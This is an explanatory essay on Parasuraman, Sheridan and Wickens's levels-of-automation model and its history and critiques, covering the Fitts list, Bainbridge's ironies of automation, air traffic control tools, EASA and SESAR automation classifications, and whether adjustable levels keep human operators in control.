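# Parasuraman's levels of automation and whether adjustable levels keep people in control

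## What levels of automation are

Levels of automation describe how much of a task a machine does and how much control a person keeps over it. Engineers and psychologists use them to design aircraft cockpits, power stations, cars and other systems that a person oversees. Most later work cites the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens were psychologists, and Thomas Sheridan was an engineer at MIT. They define automation as a device or system that partly or fully performs a function that a person did or could do.

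The words "partly or fully" make automation a matter of degree. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, borrows an example from the 2000 paper in which someone needs five copies of a ten-page document in a hurry. The photocopier offers three levels of automation. It can sort and staple the sets, sort them without stapling, or make five copies of each sheet for the person to sort and staple by hand. The levels differ both in how long they take to set on the panel and in how long the job then takes, so the highest level is not necessarily the quickest.

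This framework divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function can have a different level of automation. The scale for decisions has ten levels, from a person getting no help to a computer acting without consulting anyone. Later researchers, including Parasuraman, proposed that operators should be able to change the level while they work. Whether that keeps them in control depends on how automation affects the people who oversee it and on what "control" means.

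### Origins in undersea work

The levels are older than the 2000 model and come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm, with its own sensors and motors, that a person controls from a distance. The US Navy wanted these machines to search the seabed, recover objects and handle equipment at depths where diving was very dangerous or impossible.

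The communication link makes remote control under water hard. Sound is the only suitable long-range channel for a vehicle without a cable, and *Coping with delays*, a paper on one such vehicle, describes this channel as having very low bandwidth and a very large delay. Operators who move a joystick see the result late, in a slow sequence of pictures. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* reported that designers had so far limited these vehicles to automatic control along simple paths, either programmed in advance or homing on a target. Verplank's remedy was a display that showed the vehicle's predicted movement over the delayed picture. In simulation, people using it kept good control in conditions that otherwise made manual control practically impossible.

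Robots able to do one-off undersea jobs alone did not exist either. That left the middle ground, which Sheridan called supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that does the work, and steps in when needed. One example is a manipulator that the same laboratory was developing in the late 1970s. To program it to remove a nut, the operator steered the arm onto the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and then added steps for gripping, turning and pulling. If the arm met resistance as it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm repeated the sequence. Once the operator had saved the sequence, they could run it by pressing a single button.

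The operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. But by then the mechanical arm had moved and the control handle had not, so the operator could not continue until their positions matched again. This difficulty in taking back control recurs throughout the subject.

Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how an operator's work changes with the degree of automation. Their levels gave designers terms for the arrangements between manual control and full automation.

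### Older ways of dividing the work

Designers had been asking which jobs to give to machines since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. The report contained eleven statements about what people and the machines of the day each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the statements, which are paraphrased below.

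| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
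| Inductive reasoning | Complex operations that involve doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list means giving each function to whichever side, human or machine, does it better. According to Inagaki, two cruder rules competed with it. One was to automate everything that technology could automate and leave the rest to operators. The other was to automate only where a machine cost less than a worker. Both ignore the operator, and people who are left with the remaining functions may not be sure whether a given function is theirs or the machine's.

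Fitts's list at least considers what people are good at, but it is very general and has no numbers. To apply it, a designer would need data on human and machine performance in the particular setting, and Sheridan points out that such data mostly do not exist. An advantage also does not last all day, because people tire and run short of time. Inagaki gives the example of airline pilots, who usually steer both horizontally and vertically during takeoff and may let the automation handle the vertical part in the climb. They often hand over both in cruise and may take one back for the descent. Permanently assigning each of these two functions to either the pilot or the automation would give a designer four options, none of them practical.

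In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the first half abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this way of dividing work between people and machines. They argue that automation transforms the work people do, and that people then adapt their skills and routines to it. If they are right, a designer cannot automate one task in a job and expect the rest to stay the same.

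De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of which functions end up automated. They argue that it captures the main pattern, which is that machines get the work they do better than people. They also show that the 1951 report was more careful than its reputation suggests. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when these broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose their skill in manual flying. In 1962, Fitts himself called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The defence is fair to the report but gives designers little help, because they can know which functions tend to go to machines without knowing what sort of job remains for people.

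### Bainbridge's ironies

In her short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London examined the work that automation leaves to people, mainly in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. The people the designers distrusted therefore get the hardest part of the work and almost no practice at it.

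An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring automation may control the plant like a beginner, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant needs better than average control.

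Knowing the plant's current state is a separate problem. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act quickly on an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. An alarm can alert the operator, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer is used because it can decide faster and consider more factors than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look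 acceptable.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems give operators the least experience, and so may need the most spending on training. She suspected that the automated plants of the time still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

The paper illustrates its argument with evidence of varying strength, from a body of laboratory work on vigilance to a single plant the author happened to know. The argument has lasted because each step is plausible and can be tested. One of the proposed remedies, letting operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, is close to adjustable automation.

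### What can go wrong for the person

Researchers have since named the separate parts of this problem. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over from automation after only watching it for a while. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored expert rules, and then had it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness fell less when people had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people had gone from actively working out information to passively receiving it. The experiment covered only one laboratory task, but it supports the part of Bainbridge's argument about knowledge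 of the system's current state.

The phrase "out of the loop" has since spread, but *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus on its meaning in research on automated driving. Two studies that both report the problem may therefore have measured different things.

Automation does not reliably lower mental workload, which is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another study, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator.

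Complacency means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

Some critics regard situation awareness and workload as folk concepts that no experiment could prove wrong. In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that researchers can measure both through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and that both are distinct from performance. For example, an operator whose automation is working well can perform perfectly while knowing almost nothing about the state of the system.

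### Fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation

A division of work that suits one moment may not suit the next, so some systems allow the level of automation to change during use. In fixed automation, the designer sets the level and it stays the same, as in a car whose gearbox always changes gear by itself. In adaptive automation, the system itself changes the level. For example, the driver may normally change gear, but the gearbox shifts up on its own when the engine is about to run too fast, then returns the job to the driver. In adaptable automation, the user sets the level, as when the driver has a lever for switching between automatic and manual.

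The adaptive and the adaptable gearbox differ in who holds allocation authority, the power to decide which functions the machine does at a given moment. One product can split that authority. Many cars let the driver select manual mode but still override the choice near the engine's limits. Inagaki instead calls a shifting allocation "adaptive" if there are criteria, such as the operator's workload or performance, for deciding whether and when to reallocate functions, and treats who orders the shift as a separate and crucial question.

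The idea of shifting functions between human and computer came out of a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in cockpits. According to Inagaki, the researchers found situations in which pilot and computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They then asked why a function should belong permanently to one side when either could often do it acceptably.

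Changing the level has drawbacks, however. Bainbridge cites evidence that people need time to move from monitoring to controlling, even when they make the switch themselves, and wonders how confusing they would find display changes they had not chosen.

### Three meanings of human control

Being "in control" of an automated system can mean having the authority to intervene, because a switch, a rule or a law allows it. It can also mean being able to intervene well, with the skill, awareness and time to do so. Or it can mean actually shaping what happens, by stepping in or by considering a decision and letting it stand. Similar distinctions appear in work on "meaningful human control", the demand that people's control over automated systems be real and not only nominal. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate that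 idea to authority, ability and responsibility as separate concepts.

Authority, ability and the actual exercise of control do not always go together. Bainbridge's operator, who has a stop button but rusty skills, has authority without much ability. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Those operators were exercising control, whether or not management thought they were entitled to. People can also use the same authority differently from hour to hour. In one study that Bainbridge quotes, people let the computer assign most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

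The usual experimental measures mostly concern the operator's ability to take control. To test fault response, researchers make the automation fail and record whether and how quickly the operator notices, and how good the recovery is. This is the most direct test of ability, and it also shows a little about whether people use their control, since the operator either acts or does not. But because the researchers stage the failure, the result cannot show how often people would step in during ordinary work.

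Awareness probes are questions about the state of the system, often asked while the simulation is paused. They measure awareness, which people need in order to fix a problem, but not whether they have the skill to fix it. Asking people to rate their own awareness is a poor substitute for probes. In *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008), drivers' self-ratings differed from the probe results, and the drivers seemed not to notice when their awareness fell short.

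Workload ratings show roughly how much spare capacity a person has to intervene. A low rating may mean either that the operator has good support or that they have stopped paying attention.

Fault tests, probes and ratings don't measure authority, which depends on the design of the system and the rules around it. The natural evidence that people exercise control is a record of their overrides, changes of level and decisions that departed from the machine's proposal. This record still needs interpretation, since someone who never overrides may have agreed every time or may have stopped looking. The gap between holding authority and exercising control matters for the problem of disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to shape outcomes through their own decisions, whatever formal authority they keep. All three measures could miss this problem in an operator who recovers well from every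 staged failure but approves whatever the machine proposes on ordinary days.

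## The model of four functions and ten levels

The 2000 paper grew out of work on air traffic control. Its three authors had all served on the panel that wrote the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of how far the United States should automate its controllers' work. The panel started from a ten-level scale based on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report and concluded that the scale was best suited to choosing what to do. It therefore added a second scale for handling information and a third, with only two settings, for whether a person or a machine carries out an action.

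Parasuraman and colleagues developed this into the full model and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics* in May 2000. They split information handling into acquisition and analysis, and they let the automation of action vary by degrees. They wanted to give designers "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that designers needed one partly because automation can burden people with new work coordinating with the machine.

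### Four functions, each with its own level

The four functions mirror a simplified account in which people handle information one step after another. Real work is less orderly. For example, a controller partway through a decision may go back for more information. The National Research Council panel acknowledged such loops but treated the functions separately for convenience.

A system's automation can be high on one of the four functions and low on another, though readers often mistake the functions for steps on a single scale, with information acquisition at the bottom and action at the top. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. THAAD has fairly high automation of information acquisition, information analysis and decisions,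 but low automation of action, so a person controls whether the system acts.

The ten levels describe only decision and action selection, so it is a mistake to apply them to all four functions. For the other three, the 2000 paper gives examples of lower and higher automation but no numbered scale.

| Function | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Highlighting: the display marks an aircraft that may have a problem and still shows the rest | Filtering: the display shows only the aircraft that the computer has selected |
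| Information analysis | Prediction: the display projects where an aircraft is going | Integration: the computer combines several measurements into one value |
| Decision and action selection | Ground-proximity warning (level 4): the system recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore | Automatic ground-collision avoidance (level 7): the system takes control if the pilot does not |
| Action implementation | Manual entry: the pilot types a flight plan into the aircraft's computer | One-key execution: the pilot loads the whole plan by pressing a key |

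If the computer misjudges which aircraft matter, highlighting still leaves the missed aircraft on the display, but filtering hides it and gives the controller no sign that anything is absent.

Information analysis includes prediction, which extends something the operator can already see, such as an aircraft's track, and integration, which combines data into something new. In the National Research Council's example of integration, a computer uses the position, heading and speed of two aircraft to calculate how long they have until they meet, and can turn that time into a priority score. The score saves the controller from doing difficult mental geometry, but it also hides the details, since two pairs of aircraft can have the same score for different reasons.

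The 1998 panel tried to grade information automation by six features: filtering data, doing calculations on them, sending each user only the relevant information, showing how certain the data are, checking sensors against one another, and understanding users' requests. A system that accepts requests in ordinary language ranks above one that needs an exact string of keystrokes. The highest level of information automation requires high scores on all six features.

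Information analysis can look much like decision-making, since a good forecast often makes the choice obvious. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo separate the two by whether value judgements are involved. Automated analysis may lay out possible courses of action, but it does not usually rate them, and it leaves the underlying data in view. A decision aid has to rate the options, so its designers have already made assumptions about what matters. For example, forecasting that two aircraft will come too close requires no assumption about the importance of fuel or delay, while advising one of them to descend does. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a filter also depends on someone's judgement of what is relevant. But it explains why the model is more lenient about automating information than about automating decisions.

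Automation of action does what the operator would otherwise do by hand or voice. When an aircraft leaves a controller's sector, for instance, the controller must transfer it to a colleague. With an automated handoff, the controller still decides when to transfer the aircraft, then presses one key to complete the transfer.

### The ten levels of decision-making

The table gives the scale in plain words, from the least automation to the most.

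| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Making and carrying out every decision |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | **Approval:** nothing happens without a yes |
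| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person objects in time | **Veto:** a limited time to say no |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | **Notice afterwards:** a chance to respond to something already done |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if someone asks | **Notice on request:** knowing when to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report | **Notice at the computer's discretion** |
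| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the computer does no more than advise. At level 5 it can act only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects. The operator can stop the action at both levels, but if they are too busy, distracted or unsure to respond, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Which level is safer depends on whether a wrong action or a missed action would do more harm.

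From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the computer acts. Levels 7 to 9 differ in how much the person finds out. An operator at level 8 might have a stop button but never learn of a reason to press it.

Placing a real system on the scale takes some judgement. Parasuraman and colleagues put automatic ground-collision avoidance, at the time a proposal for combat aircraft, at level 7. But a pilot who pulls up early enough prevents the system from acting, which is a little like the veto at level 6.

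The National Research Council panel warned that its scales show relative differences in kind and are not measurements. The step from level 5 to level 6 may matter far more than the step from 2 to 3, and averaging the levels of several systems would be meaningless. The panel also noted that the upper part of the scale covers actions as well as decisions. At levels 2 to 4, the operator can carry out the chosen action by hand or have the machine do it. Above level 4, the manual option disappears because the computer's decision and action are combined.

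### How a designer chooses a level

The designer starts with one function and picks a provisional level of automation for it. The designer then considers whether that level would raise or lower the operator's mental workload, and whether the operator would still know what was going on, keep checking the machine and keep the skill to take over. Parasuraman and colleagues call these effects on human performance the primary criteria. If the level meets them, the designer applies secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. If the level fails, the designer changes it and evaluates it again, then repeats the procedure for the other functions.

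Suppose simulations show that air traffic controllers work better as decision automation rises to level 4, and worse once it goes above level 6. The designer would then consider levels 4 to 6. If the software gives poor advice in storms, and that could cause a collision, the designer would choose level 4 and test again.

Putting human performance first departs from the older rule of automating whatever technology allows. The National Research Council panel rejected that rule and recommended that the availability of computer technology never be a reason in itself to automate. A practical reason not to rely on reliability alone is that nobody can know it very well in advance.

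Engineers often estimate a system's reliability with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In the National Research Council's example, controllers lose the use of radar if the antennas, computers or displays fail, or if the controller's attention lapses. The computers fail only if both the main one and the backup do. An analyst can give each event a probability and calculate the reliability of the whole system, such as 0.997.

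The panel advised extreme caution with such figures. Each is an average, and its uncertainty can be very large when failures are rare. Software errors and human errors are both extremely hard to predict. Nobody foresees some failures, such as when a construction worker with a backhoe cut the power to the New York centre that handles approaching aircraft. The panel saw more promise in a method that Hall and colleagues used for nuclear safety in 1981. They repeated the same analysis with different rates of human error to find where those errors made a big difference and where they hardly mattered. A designer can learn from this which jobs most need a capable person without knowing the exact probabilities.

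The harm a mistake can do also varies within a single job. An automated decision to hand an aircraft to the next controller has predictable results and little risk. The results of an automated instruction to the aircraft itself are less certain, because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. The panel therefore wanted lower levels of decision automation for tasks with more uncertainty and risk.

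Some functions, however, need a response faster than any person can give, as in certain nuclear power plant operations, and the panel accepted that designers have to automate these permanently.

### Recommendations as upper limits

For air traffic control, this reasoning led to high automation of information acquisition and analysis, as long as the automation is reliable. Low-risk decisions could also be highly automated. For risky decisions, the National Research Council panel recommended going no higher than level 4, where the computer suggests one option. The 2000 paper kept this limit.

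These recommendations are maximums, not targets. If people do better with a complete list of options than with a single suggestion, the right choice is level 2, even though the limit is 4.

Save, a human-factors researcher who reviewed automated tools in a European air traffic programme, shows how this can happen in *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (2014). Some conflict-detection tools raise alerts automatically, while others check for a conflict only when the controller asks. According to validation reports, the automatic alerts gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the predictions were less accurate and the automatic tools produced too many nuisance alerts, so checking on request worked better.

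The same review compared two versions of a tool for spacing out arrivals. One showed the controller that an aircraft had to gain two minutes or more, or lose six or more. The other specified an exact speed and the time to begin the descent. In principle the exact instructions produced a more orderly queue. But terrain and local airspace restricted what the controllers could do. They preferred the vaguer advice because it let them choose among several ways to lose a few minutes, whereas a controller who could not follow the exact instructions had to ignore the tool. The review covers only particular tools and sites, so it does not establish that lower levels are generally better. It does show that the best level depends on where people use the tool, which is a reason to test a provisional level before settling on it.

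As an exception to the limit on risky decisions, the 1998 panel was willing to consider higher levels if the design prevented loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, countered complacency, and let people recover from failures. That list covers most of what Bainbridge worried about, so the exception is narrow. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put it more simply, saying that decision automation should stay at a moderate level unless designers can guarantee very high reliability, which they rarely can. They also cited experiments in which wrong advice did more damage when the computer recommended a decision than when it only supplied information.

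### One air-traffic conflict, step by step

In one hypothetical case, two airliners are cruising at the same height on crossing routes. In 20 minutes they will pass closer together than the rules allow, which controllers call a conflict. Two controllers share the sector. One watches the radar and speaks to pilots, and the other plans ahead. The tools that the National Research Council reviewed in the 1990s show what each function could look like in this case.

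**Information acquisition.** Radar supplies aircraft positions, and the computer adds flight plans and winds. The display could highlight the two airliners and fade the others, which is a fairly high level of automation that still lets the controllers see every aircraft. Removing the others from the screen would be a higher level still, but it might hide a third aircraft that is in the way of whatever the controllers decide to do.

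URET, a tool built by the MITRE Corporation, automates information analysis. It projects every flight 20 minutes ahead, using flight plans, winds and what each type of aircraft can do. It shows likely conflicts in red and possible ones in amber, so that the planning controller can see how uncertain the forecast is. This matters because people soon lose trust in a single alarm that is often wrong.

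In tests with four teams of three controllers, each with 16 hours of training, those using URET ordered fewer changes of course, speed or height, with no loss of separation. Without the tool, cautious controllers had been moving aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. URET helped controllers predict where aircraft would go, and they still made the decisions. The trial was small, but the result fits the model's preference for strong automation of analysis.

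**Decision and action selection.** In URET's planning mode, a controller can try out solutions, such as speeding up one of the aircraft by 30 knots, to see whether the red warning disappears. The computer doesn't suggest any solutions, so the decision is still close to manual even though the analysis behind it is highly automated.

Another system, CTAS, goes further. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration developed it to help manage traffic around airports, and it was in field trials at Denver and Dallas-Fort Worth. Its descent advisor proposes a way to resolve a conflict, first by changing speed or altitude, and by turning only if those will not work. The controller can accept or reject the proposal, so the advisor is at about level 4, the limit for a risky decision.

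A designer could also choose a higher level. At level 5, the computer would send the instruction once the controller agreed. At level 6, the computer might send it after 30 seconds unless the controller objected, so a controller busy with another emergency for those 30 seconds would miss the chance to stop it. At level 7, the computer would send the instruction to the pilot and then tell the controller.

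European researchers tried to develop fully automatic solutions in a programme called ARC2000, but found it hard to develop efficient algorithms. Their work contributed to a later tool, HIPS, which left the decision with the controller. It shows conflicts as red areas on the screen, and the controller drags an aircraft's path until it is clear of them. In a 1995 trial with 32 controllers, participants were very enthusiastic about HIPS. But the wider set of tools did not produce the expected gain in situation awareness, and the total workload for each pair of controllers increased.

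**Action implementation.** The controller can speak the instruction over the radio or send it as a digital message with one keystroke. Sending it is quicker, but the National Research Council recommended that controllers act by hand or voice when the computer has narrowed the options to a few, and especially when it has suggested only one. The panel reasoned that the effort of saying the instruction would encourage controllers to review it. Parasuraman and colleagues also advise keeping a human action step when decisions are highly automated. For a risky decision, "highly automated" means levels 3 and 4, the top of the advisory range, because from level 5 the computer carries out the action itself.

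The panel wanted a similar step in the cockpit. A digital message that affects the control of the aircraft should enter the flight computer only if the pilot chooses to load it. Two people would then have handled the instruction before the aircraft moved.

This advice deliberately keeps some work that a machine could do faster, and there was little evidence for it at the time. The National Research Council thought that CTAS controllers were less likely to become complacent because they still gave every instruction aloud. But CTAS had not yet failed in operation, so nobody had seen whether controllers would catch a serious mistake. Requiring a person to act guarantees a chance to object, but a controller under pressure might read out a suggestion without taking it in, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs.

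The same concern applies to THAAD. If the computer has already gathered the information, analysed it and selected a response, the person who controls the final action may have little except the information the computer provides to judge that response by.

### What the model leaves open

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that they had not weighted their criteria. Designers who follow their procedure consider workload, awareness, complacency, skill, reliability and the consequences of errors, but it does not specify how much awareness to give up for a lower workload. Two designers could follow it faithfully and choose different levels, which weakens the claim to "an objective basis". The procedure covers the right criteria in a sensible order but leaves the hardest trade-offs to designers' judgement. Some later researchers have tried to calculate these trade-offs with expected-value models.

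Parasuraman and his colleagues also didn't decide how many levels the other three functions should have. Save's team ran into this gap when they tried to classify real tools, so they made their own scales from theory and 26 examples. Above the manual baseline, the scales have five levels each for information acquisition and analysis, six for decisions and eight for action.

Separate scales make some changes easier to describe. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that instructs the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Normally the pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus connected the system to the autopilot, which can now fly the manoeuvre itself. In Save's scheme, this raises the automation of action from the second level to the sixth. The level of decision automation stays the same because the system selects the manoeuvre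 in both cases. Save argues that the pilot is still in the loop, though some people concluded otherwise, because the crew must monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also adapted the model, using the four functions to classify AI systems in its guidance on machine learning. Level 1A covers support for acquiring and analysing information, and Level 1B covers support for decisions. From Level 2A upwards, the system decides and acts automatically. A system that does several things gets the highest level that any of them reaches. This is a practical way for a regulator to decide how much scrutiny a product needs, but it puts the functions in a single order. Someone who knows only the EASA version could easily think of automation as a single scale, which the 2000 model avoids.

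EASA also states how much authority the user has at each level. It is full up to Level 2A, partial at 2B, limited at 3A, where the user can override the system after an alert, and absent at 3B, where nobody supervises. EASA calls it full at Level 2A because the user can check every decision and override every action, as when a pilot breaks off an automatic landing. That label is generous, because the landing goes ahead unless the pilot stops it, and the ten-level scale puts such a system at level 6 or higher.

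EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of this guidance for comment. It extends the technical guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or not present at all.

Plans for European air traffic control also go beyond the limits of 1998 and 2000. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates European research on air traffic management, uses its own numbered levels in its *Automation roadmap*. By 2035 it aims to reach level 2, which is close to the old limit: the computer works out the best solution and a person has the final say. By 2045 it aims to reach level 4 in certain phases of flight, with the system running fully autonomously under a person's supervision and machines exchanging most routine messages without speech. This would remove both the limit on decisions and the spoken action step, at least within a scope that the designers define in advance.

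The roadmap would be consistent with the 2000 model if that scope contained only low-risk tasks, or if designers could show that the system was reliable enough and that people could still recover from its failures. The second condition will be difficult to meet, because the system is meant to suggest returning to a lower level when it detects that it may be about to leave its scope. People would then get the work back just as it became unusual.

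At level 3 of the same roadmap, controllers would choose which aircraft the automation guides. This is adaptable automation. In presenting their 2000 model, Parasuraman and colleagues noted that a level need not stay fixed during use, but they did not develop the idea. Their procedure sets a level for each function at the design stage, but does not cover who may change it later or how the change affects the operator. EASA's classification is also fixed. It records the highest capability a system offers, even if the actual level of automation varies between phases of a flight.

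The National Research Council's 1998 panel had gone a little further, recommending that designers who automate decisions to a high degree consider adaptable automation, which users can adjust to their needs and workload. The panel expected this to help regulate workload, reduce complacency and preserve manual skills. It also reported that very little research had tested whether it matters if the operator or the system adjusts the automation.

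## Whether a scale of levels describes control well

Operators who can change the level of automation during their work need to know what they gain and lose at each setting. Critics doubt that a number from one to ten conveys enough information for that. They are mostly thinking of the short list of ten levels, which omits much of the table it came from.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table was three pages long. It had separate columns for what the person and the computer do, with arrows showing which steps depend on which. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so it described one decision and not a whole job. The list most people cite keeps only the descriptions, nearly all of them about the computer.

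### How each side relies on the other

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that levels show how people and machines divide work but not how they rely on each other while doing it. They call this reliance interdependence. It is hard when the work cannot go ahead without it, as when an action needs someone's approval before it can start. It is soft when the work could go ahead without it but goes better with it, as when one teammate warns another of an obstacle or mentions running late. Johnson and colleagues think soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, without data.

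They use a version of level 6 to show what a level leaves out. In this version, the computer selects an action, informs the person in time to stop it, and then carries it out. For each step, they list what each side needs from the other. A person who has to approve an action needs the reasoning behind it and some idea of how certain the computer's answer is. The computer needs the person's preferences to select a suitable action, and before acting it needs the limits on what it may do. The exercise also showed that none of the listed steps is for stopping the computer, although the description says the person has time to do so.

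The same system can also fit contradictory labels. A rating of six out of ten suggests that the machine is semi-autonomous. It could also be called fully autonomous, because it can do the whole task without help, or not autonomous at all, because it works only at a person's direction.

A lower level of automation does not always give the person more influence. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few. If the person cannot find out which options it removed, that narrowing may already have determined the outcome.

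Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, accepts part of this criticism, agreeing that the scale is mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision and much less about how people and computers collaborate. But Cummings defends the scale as a teaching aid that nobody intended as rigid design criteria. Many control engineers regard the operator as a disturbance to design out of the system, and the levels gave them a way to picture and debate other arrangements.

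David Kaber, an engineer who has developed scales of this kind, treats levels and interdependence as complementary. In the talk *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), he suggested using levels for the first concept of a system and analysing interdependence later, during detailed design and with prototypes. This order is sensible, but adopting it means accepting the critics' point about control, because an operator's ability to use a veto depends on the warning, the explanation and the stop button, all of which designers settle after they have chosen the level.

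### Automation and control as two dimensions

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to putting human control and full automation at opposite ends of one scale, because every gain in automation then counts as a loss of control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces the scale with a chart that has automation on one axis and human control on the other. The examples below are Shneiderman's.

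| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts |
| **Low human control** | Mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Designers should usually aim for both high human control and high automation, but not always. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide to deploy it. Shneiderman also warns against too much human control and approves of the interlock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

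The 2000 model can already account for some of this. It gives action and decisions separate levels, so it can describe a surgical robot that has high automation of action but leaves the surgeon in control because very little of the decision-making is automated. Shneiderman knows about the four functions but thinks the model still implies that full automation is the goal. That reading is harsh, because the 2000 paper set upper limits on automating risky decisions.

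Within a single decision, there is a real trade-off between automation and human control. If the computer acts without asking, the person has no say beforehand, however good the display is. Shneiderman's criticism works better against using one number for a whole system, which is how many people have encountered the levels. His chart is also weak because its control axis has no units. Before designers can place a system on it, they have to work out how much control people have, which is harder than placing the system.

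The critics also disagree with one another. Johnson and colleagues want machines to become better team members. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners" and wants people to see them as devices to operate. Both sides still want machines that people can direct.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The armed services had spent significant time and money defining autonomy, and had used the levels as milestones in their roadmaps for developing unmanned vehicles.

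The board gave two main reasons. First, a mission involves many simultaneous functions, only some of which need a person, so a vehicle can be at several levels at the same time. Second, a programme that aims for a certain level concentrates on what the computer can do and neglects what the crew needs to work with it. The resulting systems handle surprises badly, and the services have to add staff to compensate.

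The board thought that the military underused proven capabilities, such as automatic take-off and landing, and that talk of levels made commanders more afraid of machines acting without limits. It reassured them that no machine acts with complete independence, any more than a soldier does, because people supervise every system to some degree. This is a weak assurance about control, since "some degree" could mean close supervision or almost none.

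The board's own report contains much of the argument for keeping levels. In it, the board blames the roadmaps on a misreading of Sheridan, whose levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that he was surprised how seriously people took the published levels. The board's advice is therefore a reason not to use levels as targets for development, but a much weaker reason not to use them to describe a particular decision.

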